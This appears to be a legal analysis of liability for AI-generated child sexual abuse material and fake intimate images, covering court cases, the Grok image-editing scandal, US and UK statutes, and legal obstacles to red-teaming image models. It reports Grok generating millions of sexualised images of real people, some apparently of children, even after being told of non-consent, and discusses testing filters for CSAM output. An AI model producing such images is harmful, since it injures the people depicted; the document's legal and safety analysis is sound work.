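*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies had known for years that the group used their services to recruit and raise money. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and that the companies had treated the group like any other users. Their recommendation systems matched content to users regardless of what it was. The Court left room for liability if a supplier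 helps in an unusual way or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to terrorists would be enough to make the supplier liable.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun companies for supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. A federal statute protects gun manufacturers from most such suits, but an exception can apply if a manufacturer knowingly aided illegal sales. The Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this. The companies may have known that some dealers broke the law, but Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the companies aided, and failing to police dealers more strictly was not enough. The Court contrasted this with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company had encouraged a small-town doctor to buy enormous quantities of morphine.

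In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the internet provider Cox had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that their accounts had been used to pirate music. A jury had awarded the record companies a billion dollars. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company is not liable for customers' copyright infringement merely because it serves the public and knows that some will infringe. The company must intend the infringement, which a plaintiff can show only by proving that the company encouraged it or offered a service tailored to it. Two justices agreed with the result but thought this rule was unnecessarily narrow.

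These decisions give the laboratory in Case 1 strong protection, because it supplies everyone on the same terms and cannot identify any wrongdoer among its users. They give the adapter almost no protection, because a model tuned to make sexual images of real people is tailored for abuse.

Operators of hosted models are in between. *Cox* helps them, since even notices about particular accounts did not prove intent. But an image service makes the picture the user requests, while an internet provider only carries data. Twitter was also indifferent to what its users posted, unlike a company that trains a model to comply with some requests and refuse others. A court could reasonably find that such an operator participates more actively than Cox or Twitter did, though it would still need evidence of intent. The decisions on copyright and federal statutes do not bind a state court interpreting its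 own criminal law.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's investigation will test whether a chatbot's answers can make a company an accomplice to murder under the state's aiding and abetting rule, even if the answers were factual and publicly available, as OpenAI says. The state can easily show that the suspect asked questions and received answers. Intent is harder to prove, because under Florida's standard jury instructions a helper must have had a conscious intent that the crime be committed. The Florida Attorney General's Office mentions no employee in its announcement who had read the suspect's chat logs before the shooting. If nobody had, nobody at OpenAI could have intended to help this gunman. Attorney General Uthmeier has said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person, but a prosecutor cannot combine a program's answers with a state of mind that no human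 had.

The prosecutors seem to understand this, judging by their subpoena. They asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and its policies on reporting crimes to the police, going back to March 2024. They also asked for a list of the employees working on ChatGPT and organisation charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting. Those records could show who was responsible for safety and what they had been told. But they are likely to support, at most, a case that the company was careless, which is not enough to make it an accomplice.

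In September 2026 Uthmeier said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* lists heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring among his proposals. He may doubt that existing law covers OpenAI, or he may simply want penalties that suit companies, which cannot go to prison. Later that month, WFSU News' *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) still described the criminal investigation as a search for possible charges, while the state continued its civil suit.

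### Grok

The case against the operator is much stronger for Grok's image editor, because the image itself was the harmful output and the company was publicly warned about it within days. Image generation and editing were available to all Grok users in December 2025. Users of the social network X, which belongs to the same group of companies, could post someone's photograph with a short request, and Grok would publish an edited version in reply. Many users asked it to undress women in this way.

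The best-known estimates of the scale come from samples. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew 20,000 images at random from about 4.6 million that Grok had published on X in 11 days around the new year. It used an AI tool to help classify them and estimated that about three million of the total were realistic sexualised images of people. About 100 images in the sample appeared to show children in a sexualised way, which scales up to about 23,000 in the total. Because the sample contained so few of these images, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The New York Times, using a different method and a nine-day period, estimated that at least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images were sexualised images of women.

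These figures are reliable enough to show an enormous problem, but they are not a count of crimes. The Center's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and its researchers did not examine the prompts or original photographs, so they could not tell who had consented. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 images as CSAM, which goes further than the estimate. Some certainly could be, but the legal definition varies by country, and someone would have to look at each image to decide.

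#### The company's response

X at first publicly blamed users. In early January it announced through its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company then stopped nonpaying users from generating or editing images, and later in January it announced changes meant to prevent edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

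Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November under consumer-protection law. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports Virginia's allegations that the restriction to paying users merely made the abuse profitable, and that people could still make sexualised images through Grok's separate app and website. Virginia also quotes Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its answers. The prompt instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "girl" do not necessarily mean a child. If the quotations are accurate, they are better evidence than the number of images because they record a choice people at the company made.

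xAI, now renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics and that people who try to create such material should be prosecuted. It has also sued some of them. In July it filed a case in Texas against a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate CSAM in breach of its terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, calls this apparently the first suit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. By late November the company had brought at least three.

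The company is right that a user who deliberately makes CSAM is the main offender. But his guilt does not excuse the operator, just as the customers' guilt did not excuse the publican in *Tuck v Robson*. The operator has a good defence to a charge of aiding if the user defeated a strong filter, but not if the user got what he wanted by typing a plain request.

#### What regulators have done

By early December 2026, authorities had opened many investigations and finished few. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the sexual deepfakes had violated the country's privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*).

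In the UK, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January. On 3 February it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the investigation covers the company that runs the social network but not the one that built the model. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make rules on illegal AI-generated content, which could extend to companies that build models.

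According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in October, when the regulator narrowed it to illegal content and related complaints. Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue but had not yet issued a provisional finding. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people after users told it those people did not consent. Britain's data regulator has separate investigations of X and xAI, according to PBS's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026).

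The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished. Very large platforms in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X classed the spread of CSAM as a low risk. Such reports could also matter in a criminal case, because they show which risks the company considered and which it left out.

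French prosecutors have gone furthest towards criminal liability. They raided X's offices in February and summoned Musk for questioning. In May they opened a criminal investigation into Musk and X. It covers CSAM and deepfakes, among other matters, according to Davies (2026) in *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*. The translated statement in Tech Policy Press' *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* lists complicity in possessing CSAM, and the distribution of it by an organised group. The complicity allegation treats someone else as the main offender and X as a helper. Prosecutors have not established guilt, and they will still have to show what people at the company knew.

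### Whose knowledge counts inside a company

A company can know or intend something only through the people who work for it. English courts traditionally looked for its "directing mind", usually a director or someone to whom the board had delegated its powers. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a supermarket charged the full price for washing powder it was advertising at a discount, because the store manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager was not Tesco's directing mind, so the company could blame him and escape conviction. This rule favours large companies, because the people in them who know what is going wrong rarely sit on the board.

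The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it easier to convict a company. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* explains that a company is now liable if a senior manager commits any crime "within the actual or apparent scope of their authority". A 2023 Act had created a similar rule, but only for economic crimes. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to run it. The head of an AI company's image products would probably qualify, but an employee who reviews flagged conversations would not.

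The senior manager must still have committed a crime, including its fault element. Suppose a reviewer knows that customers are making fake intimate images, an engineer knows that the filter is off, and the head of the product knows neither. No senior manager has the knowledge needed for complicity, even though the company's staff have it between them. American federal courts are stricter and can convict a company for a crime that any employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court even let a jury add together what different employees knew, but adding up knowledge does not create an intention to help a criminal.

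Sections 46A and 66I also extend liability from the company to a director or manager who consented to its offence or connived at it. Consenting means knowing what is happening and agreeing to it, while conniving means knowing and letting it continue without saying anything. Carelessness is not enough, although Parliament could have included it, as it did in British health and safety law, which also punishes directors whose neglect leads to a company's offence.

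This rule could produce an odd result under section 66I. The company can be guilty if a reasonable person would think its product was for making fake intimate images, even if nobody at the company thought so. But a director who knew nothing of what made the product look that way would not be guilty of consenting or conniving, while one who had read the complaints, seen the advertisements and approved another month of sales probably would be.

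Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Keeping the team that small is not a crime in itself, but somebody senior presumably decided to do it or allowed it. If that person also knew in January what users were doing and kept the feature running, a prosecutor would have evidence of knowledge at the relevant level of seniority.

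In the Tumbler Ridge case, the reviewers who examined the attacker's account were probably too junior for their state of mind to count as the company's under the British rule. But if British Columbia is right that the company's leaders rejected a recommendation to notify the police, the warning reached people whose state of mind could count. To convict them or the company as accomplices under English law, a prosecutor would still have to prove that they meant to help the attacker, and a decision not to call the police is far from enough to prove that.

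## Keeping and distributing the output

If the user in Case 1 keeps the fake nude picture of his colleague to himself, she may never know it exists, but once he passes it on, strangers and coworkers may see it and she cannot get every copy back. American and English law both punish people who spread such pictures, but they differ on keeping them privately, especially when the picture shows nobody real.

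### What harm a private image does

A picture of a real person can wrong her even if its owner keeps it private, because he has used her likeness in a way she would refuse. It also puts her at risk, since he may lose his phone or post the picture after a quarrel. But she suffers most of the harm only if other people see it.

CSAM is a harder case because a model can generate a realistic image of a child who does not exist. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes seven kinds of harm from AI-generated CSAM. It can depict real children, including past victims of abuse. Offenders use it to groom or blackmail children, teenagers make it of their classmates, and sellers profit from it. Police have a harder time finding real victims because of it. It may also make abuse seem normal to viewers and lead some of them to offend.

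Most of these harms arise only if the image depicts a real child or involves someone besides its owner, such as a blackmail victim or a buyer. Images burden the police mainly when they circulate and officers must work out whether a child needs rescuing. When a person generates a picture of an invented child and shows it to nobody, the main worry is how the picture affects that person.

The evidence on whether viewing CSAM leads people to abuse children is weak. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite Insoll and colleagues, who found in 2022 that CSAM users who viewed it more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. But the people most inclined to abuse children may also view the most. Some studies of whole populations, however, link wider access to pornography with fewer sexual offences. Those studies compared periods or places without a controlled experiment,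 so they cannot establish cause either.

In 2018 the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri explored the contrary view, suggesting that making and using such material may not be inherently harmful where no real child is involved, and that for some people it might replace real offences. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that some widely used models learned from datasets containing CSAM, so real children may be implicated even when a picture shows an invented child. They also reject the comparison with supervised drug treatment, because people use AI-generated CSAM in private, without limits, and often among others who encourage them. They don't rule out that some carefully controlled material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM, might help certain people avoid offending, but they want research on it to meet strict standards of ethics and evidence.

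Their reply succeeds against the claim that AI-generated CSAM in general is harmless, but it is weaker for a person who views an invented image alone. The abuse images in a model's training data are a strong reason to hold the developer responsible, but they don't show that one more private picture injures anyone. A legislature that bans keeping such pictures is therefore acting largely as a precaution. It can fairly say that the owner loses little of value, but American courts require a stronger justification.

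### From Stanley to Anderegg

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his home. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, which is roughly patently offensive sexual material without serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. But the Court held that a state has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own ..." what he may read or watch.

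The Court refused to extend this protection to photographs of real children in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990). Ohio was trying to protect the children rather than the viewer's mind. Each photograph was a lasting record of abuse, and demand for such photographs encouraged people to produce more.

That reasoning depends on a real victim. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors. The government argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that the images encouraged abuse and sustained the market for real material, and that prosecutors could not always tell them from real ones. The Court rejected all four arguments. It thought the link to actual abuse was too remote, and it doubted that anyone would risk prosecution for abusing a real child if a computer image would do. But it left room for the government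 to prove a stronger and more direct link later.

Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law that covers only obscene images, whether or not the child exists. Prosecutors used it against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. They allege that he used Stable Diffusion to generate realistic images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

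On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The government had conceded that the images showed no actual child. The judges held that *Stanley* was based on the privacy of the home rather than on what the films showed, and that the government was repeating arguments it had lost in 2002. They had misgivings about applying such an old case to modern image generators, but only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions.

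The judges also looked for research themselves and found it inconclusive, according to a footnote in the full opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The federal sentencing commission found in 2021 that almost 44% of people sentenced for possessing child pornography had also done something worse, before or during the offence. But it had reported in 2012 that, according to most research, viewing such material does not by itself cause people to commit sex offences.

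Two of the three judges added that the Supreme Court should give more guidance when a suitable case arises. They raised an argument the government had not made, that developers who train models on real CSAM may add to the demand for it. That argument would make the problem more like the one in *Osborne*, but it is a better reason to punish people who collect such training data than people who only use the finished model.

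The ruling still stood on 10 November, when Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, urged the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The government normally has 90 days to ask that court to hear a case, which gives it until late November, though it can seek an extension or a rehearing first. The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and Anderegg still faces the other three charges.

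The protection is also narrow. Someone who alters a photograph of a neighbour's child cannot rely on the ruling, because the 2002 decision treated such images separately because they harm real children. *Stanley* does not give anyone a right to obtain obscene material either. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, another appeals court, rejected a First Amendment argument from a man whom a jury had convicted of receiving obscene anime images of children.

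The distinction between having and obtaining made sense for reels of film, which somebody had to sell or send. A person with an image model can make the picture where he keeps it. If the government may punish him for producing the picture but not for possessing it, the right to possess it protects him very little. If it may punish neither, American law cannot reach him until he shares something. The appeal concerned only the possession charge, so the Seventh Circuit did not have to decide whether the government may punish production.

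### Private keeping in England

English law does not give this protection to possession at home. A person who possesses an indecent photograph of a child, or a realistic computer-made equivalent, can go to prison for up to five years. For pornographic images of children that are obvious drawings or cartoons, the maximum is three years. The human rights to privacy and free expression apply, but Parliament may limit them for a good enough reason, so it does not need the direct proof of harm that the US Supreme Court wanted.

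Under the English rule, prosecutors don't have to prove that the child in an image exists, which becomes harder to do as AI images improve. The rule is also easier to justify than most of the possession offences that Ashworth criticised, because the owner can see what the picture shows and has almost no legitimate use for it. But if Moen and Sterri are right about even a few people, England imprisons some people who have harmed nobody.

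English law punishes a person who creates a fake intimate image of an adult but has no general offence of keeping one. The person who receives the colleague's picture in Case 1 can therefore keep it on his phone without committing a crime.

| Image | Keeping it at home in the US | Keeping it at home in England | Passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child's abuse | Crime | Crime | Crime in both countries |
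| Realistic, obscene AI image of an invented child | Protected by the Seventh Circuit's ruling; unsettled elsewhere | Crime | Crime in both countries |
| Fake intimate image of a real adult | No federal offence | No general offence, though creating it is one | Crime in both countries, under different tests |

### The crime of publishing

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a US federal crime to publish fake intimate images, which it calls "digital forgeries". To qualify, an image must show an identifiable person, and a reasonable person must be unable to tell it from a real picture.

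For an image of an adult, the prosecutor must prove that the accused knowingly published it online without the consent of the person shown, and either meant to cause harm or caused it. The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. The image must not concern a matter of public interest or show something the person had chosen to expose in public. Agreeing to let someone make a picture does not mean agreeing to its publication. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

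If the image shows a minor, the prosecutor must instead prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse somebody sexually, and the maximum sentence is three years. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, so blackmailers can be prosecuted even if they never post anything.

The Act does not define "publish". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a court could decide that sending a picture to one person by email or direct message is not publishing it. In English law, by contrast, showing the image to one person is enough under section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, and the prosecutor does not have to prove harm. The basic offence carries up to six months in prison, or two years if the sharer wanted to cause distress or humiliation or did it for sexual gratification.

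The first person convicted under the American Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, and he sent fake videos of one of them to her co-workers (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years (404 Media, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026). Most of that sentence presumably reflects his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children. Because he pleaded guilty, the case did not settle what "publish" means.

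In June 2026 the Justice Department also seized several websites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

### Liability that begins with notice

A conviction does not remove an image from the internet, so the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* gives platforms a separate duty to do so, which began on 19 May 2026. The victim sends a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, and gives her contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. The Act exempts email but clearly covers social networks and video-sharing sites. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) predicts that enforcers will also apply it to messaging and gaming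 services.

The platform does not have to search for unlawful pictures before anyone complains. Its liability begins with notice, which suits an intermediary that stores millions of files it has never looked at. Nobody at the platform has chosen to support this particular wrong until the request arrives. Blame is much easier to justify if the platform then chooses to leave up a known picture of a known person. The platform also learns from the notice that the person shown did not consent, which a filter cannot detect.

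The removal duty is better read as covering fakes, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. There is some doubt because the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal provisions also mention "digital forgeries". The Congressional Research Service sets out both readings.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty. Before the deadline, its chairman wrote to remind 15 companies of it, including Meta, TikTok and X, and the agency opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act (FTC, 2026). It also warned 12 "nudify" sites, which could face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). In September it was still explaining to victims how to report a platform that had missed the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform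 that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The letters themselves impose no penalty, so the duty's force will depend on what the agency does when a company ignores one.

In February 2026 the British government announced that it would also require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, and it used the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* to create the duty. A platform that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The government also wanted a single report of an image to be enough, whereas an American victim must send a request to every platform where the picture appears.

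A picture can spread widely even in 48 hours. If somebody posts one and the number of copies doubles every six hours, there are four copies after 12 hours and 256 after 48. If the platform then deletes the original and half of the copies, 128 remain, and some may be on sites that ignore removal requests or be slightly cropped and so no longer count as identical. The doubling rate is invented, but for any picture that spreads this way, most of the benefit comes from acting in the first few hours.

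### Section 230 and a company's own output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents American courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man asked AOL to remove hoax messages that gave out his telephone number, and sued when it was slow to do so. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even though he had notified the company. The judges feared that companies would otherwise delete anything that drew a complaint.

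The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* departs from that approach for one kind of content, but it does not specify how its removal duty relates to Section 230. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies have used Section 230 against other FTC claims with mixed success. A court would probably be reluctant to let Section 230 defeat a duty that Congress created later and specifically for platforms. In any case, Section 230 has never barred federal criminal prosecutions.

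The operator of a generative model supplies the output instead of merely storing it. Section 230 protects a service only against liability for information supplied by "another information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose chatbot composes an answer seems to be at least partly responsible for creating it, so the protection should not apply.

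The company can reply that the user wrote the prompt and that the model learned everything from other people's work. This argument is fair when a chatbot accurately repeats a passage from someone's website, but poor when a user uploads a photograph of a clothed woman and the service returns a nude picture, because the service added the nudity that makes the picture harmful. When Grok posted such pictures on X, the companies behind it both made and published them.

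Some judges have moved in this direction. At argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond selecting other people's material and would not qualify for protection, though the Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit let a mother sue over videos that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her ten-year-old daughter, who died after attempting a dangerous challenge. The court treated the recommendations as TikTok's own speech. If choosing which videos to show can be a company's own speech, composing a new answer is an even clearer example. Other courts have read Section 230 more broadly, and the Third Circuit's reasoning does not bind them.

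In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, the chatbot company relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. The judge let most of the case proceed and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

Losing this protection does not make a company liable. In Case 2, if the chatbot's answers count as the company's own words, the injured people could pursue their claim but would still have to prove every part of it.

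### How much distribution liability can do

Making distribution the main point of liability has considerable advantages. The victim is identifiable, and the sharer knows what the picture shows. The court does not have to predict what someone else will do later, or decide whether it is fair to blame the accused for it. A ban on sharing also does not burden the many people who use image models lawfully. In the United States it is easier to defend constitutionally than a ban on keeping, as the charges that Anderegg still faces suggest.

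The main weakness of punishment at this stage is that the victim has usually suffered the worst of the harm by the time the police have a case. Sharers may use anonymous accounts, live abroad or number in the thousands, each adding a little to the damage. Strahler was unusual in telephoning his victims and leaving voicemails. Prosecuting people who share pictures also does little about an adapter who gives thousands of strangers the means to make new ones. Punishment at this stage is very fair to the accused, but it doesn't protect the colleague well on its own.

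The person who posts her picture in Case 1 has probably committed a crime in both countries, even if someone else generated it. In England, it is enough that he shared it intentionally, without her consent and without reasonably believing that she had consented. In the United States, the prosecutor would also have to show that he meant to harm her or did harm her, and distress or damage to her reputation would count as harm.

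He might have a better argument in the United States if he thought the photograph was real. The Act has separate offences for real and fake images, so he could claim that he did not knowingly publish a forgery. A prosecutor could answer that he knew he was publishing an intimate picture of her, and that "knowingly" requires no more. The wording leaves this unclear, but it would be strange if he escaped liability because the fake was convincing.

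Under English law, the user who sent him the picture is guilty of sharing it. The user's liability under the American Act may depend on whether a message to one person counts as publishing. The colleague can ask the platform to take the picture down without waiting for that question to be settled or finding out who posted it.

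## What over-broad offences cost

Punishing someone for posting a picture usually comes too late to help the victim, so legislatures are tempted to create offences that apply earlier and to more people. Such offences also burden people who have harmed nobody. In *Overcriminalization* (2008), the American legal philosopher Douglas Husak argued that the United States had far too many criminal offences and, partly as a result, far too much punishment.

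When the state punishes people, it deliberately makes them suffer and publicly condemns them. Husak thinks everyone has a right not to be treated this way without a very good reason, so whoever proposes a new crime has to justify it. He adapted part of his test for criminal laws from the one American courts apply to restrictions on advertising, which most criminal laws never have to pass.

### Husak's limits on punishing risk

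Four of Husak's limits matter most for offences that punish a risk of harm. The risk must be substantial, and the offence must make the harm less likely. The accused must be culpable with regard to the eventual harm, not merely for doing the forbidden act. The offence must cover no more conduct than it needs to.

Husak adds that a state may punish someone for risking a harm only if it could punish someone for causing that harm directly. Most CSAM and intimate-image abuse easily meets this condition. But the Seventh Circuit held that an American state cannot punish a man for keeping an obscene picture of an invented child at home. If that is right, then on Husak's principle the state cannot punish him for having a model merely because he might keep such a picture.

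The table applies the four limits to four simplified offences. A "capable model" is a general-purpose model that can produce CSAM or fake intimate images.

| Offence | Substantial risk? | Real prevention? | Culpable towards the harm? | No wider than needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple possession of a capable model | No, for a typical holder | Little, since abusers can download another copy | No | No |
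| Possession with intent to make unlawful images | Yes | Some, where the holder left evidence of intent | Yes | Yes |
| Supply without safeguards | Yes, if the model is capable and popular | Yes for a hosted service, less for open weights | Only if the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness | Doubtful, since a regulator could enforce the same precautions |
| Knowing supply for a criminal purpose | Yes | Yes for new downloads, but not for existing copies | Yes | Yes |

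The possession and supply offences involve different levels of risk because a typical holder is very unlikely to cause harm, while someone who supplies a million copies probably supplies some abusers.

Section 77 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* resembles the last offence in the table. It covers anyone who provides, maintains or moderates an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is ten years, twice the maximum for making or possessing a CSAM generator, but a heavy penalty is easier to defend when the prosecutor has to prove that intention. Neither offence was in force by late August.

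Supply without safeguards is the hardest offence to assess against Husak's limits, because he gives no figure for a substantial risk and legislators seldom know in advance how much harm an offence will prevent. The limits are still useful because they show what a legislature would have to add to the offence, such as proof that the supplier knew of the danger and an exemption for models too weak to be dangerous.

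### Why broad offences appeal to prosecutors

William Stuntz, a Harvard law professor, explained in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) why legislatures so often ignore limits like these. Suppose an offence has three elements: having a model, knowing what it can do, and intending to abuse someone with it. Intent is the hardest to prove, so the legislature can drop that element and trust prosecutors to charge only people they believe intend abuse.

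Under a broad offence, the prosecutor decides what the accused person's purpose was, and a jury never considers it. Most defendants will plead guilty because they have no defence to the simpler charge, which saves the cost of a trial. Legislators can claim to be tough on abuse, and voters rarely blame them for criminalising harmless people if nobody prosecutes those people. Stuntz concluded that legislators and prosecutors both gain from broad offences.

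His account may be too gloomy. In *Democracy and Decriminalization* (2007), Darryl Brown pointed out that American state legislatures also reject many proposed crimes and repeal others. British prosecutors are not elected, and they must consider whether a case is in the public interest. But they also have limited budgets, and an offence that is easy to prove is cheaper to prosecute anywhere.

Parliament can add a check by requiring the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the prosecution service, to consent to a prosecution. The 2026 Act requires this consent before anyone is prosecuted for possessing certain kinds of pornography, but section 46A, on CSAM generators, does not.

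### Testing a model without committing a crime

Safety testing is the clearest example of how a broad offence can defeat its own purpose. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail. If a tester asks an image model for CSAM and the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image with the same request an offender would use.

Thorough testing makes the problem worse because it is likely to produce more illegal images. If a model's safeguards fail once in every 1,000 attempts, ten attempts have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts and should expect to produce three illegal images.

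Punishing this tester would fail almost every part of Husak's test. The tester does not want anyone to abuse a child, and finding the fault makes abuse less likely. Some control is still reasonable, because a test image may resemble a real child, someone may leak it, and viewing such images can harm staff.

#### What testers say they cannot do

The British government accepted in November 2025 that companies were "legally blocked" from testing models for such material, or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. According to its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, developers could not identify when safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

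American testers describe similar problems. Thorn, a charity that builds child-protection technology, relies on partners authorised to hold CSAM for feedback on how its detection models perform. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that waiting for this feedback slows the work. He said Thorn would do more red teaming if it could, but that "there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky".

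Companies therefore test with lawful substitutes. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a paper from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, says that this still gives useful results but that the legal limits restrict what testing can reveal. A model may refuse every lawful substitute and still produce the illegal image, or the other way round.

Researchers at MIT and Thorn have found a way around part of the problem by examining the small add-on files that adapters use to specialise image models. They feed random data through the model, measure how the add-on changes its internal calculations, and stop before it produces a picture. In their tests, the method identified every add-on made for CSAM, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. The website in Case 1 could use a method like this to check uploads.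 It would help the laboratory much less, because the laboratory needs to know what its general-purpose model can do before anyone has specialised it.

Weak testing has causes besides the law. In *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, the technology blog Pixel Envy supports protecting testers but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven leading developers and found that none comprehensively protected outside researchers. A company can close a researcher's account even if no prosecutor would bring a charge.

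#### Evidence against the tester

A laboratory that tests its model creates a record of what it knew. Under the British offences of assisting crime, a prosecutor could use the failures in that record to show that the laboratory believed people would misuse the model. A laboratory that never tested would have no such record. The law can therefore reward ignorance, as it can with websites that host models, unless it also treats failure to test as a fault.

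Raw test results are also easy to misread. The Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts than in ten million. The failure rate is 50% in the first case and 0.005% in the second. A company that fears bad press or prosecution may prefer a smaller test that finds fewer faults.

### Three ways to treat testers

#### Britain: permission from a minister

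English law already gives testers a little protection. A person who makes an indecent image of a child has a defence if they prove that making it was necessary to prevent or detect crime. A company could argue that its tests prevent crime, but it would have to persuade a court that they were necessary. Section 46B contains a similar defence for CSAM generators but omits the word "necessary", so a tester may have a better defence for holding an abusive model than for making an image with it.

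Section 111 of the 2026 Act instead lets ministers make regulations that give a defence to people they have authorised to test technology. Ministers can set conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission, and they can make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations, Parliament approves them and a minister authorises the tester.

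The defence can cover many offences, including making CSAM, possessing a CSAM generator, creating or requesting a fake intimate image, and possessing a "paedophile manual". The last of these will extend to advice on creating CSAM, so without the defence it might cover a tester's own notes on which requests got past a filter.

The list does not include section 66I, on making or supplying generators of fake intimate images. A laboratory that removed its model's safeguards to test how easily others could remove them might count as adapting such a generator. It would have to rely on that section's own defence, that it took all reasonable steps to prevent abuse. Ministers should use their power to add section 66I to the list by regulation.

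#### The EU: an exception that depends on national law

Under recital 13 of the European Union's 2026 regulation, the ban on AI systems that produce CSAM should not prevent red teaming to assess whether a system complies, provided that national law gives the tester a defence. EU countries must punish people who deal with CSAM "without right", and each country decides who has a right.

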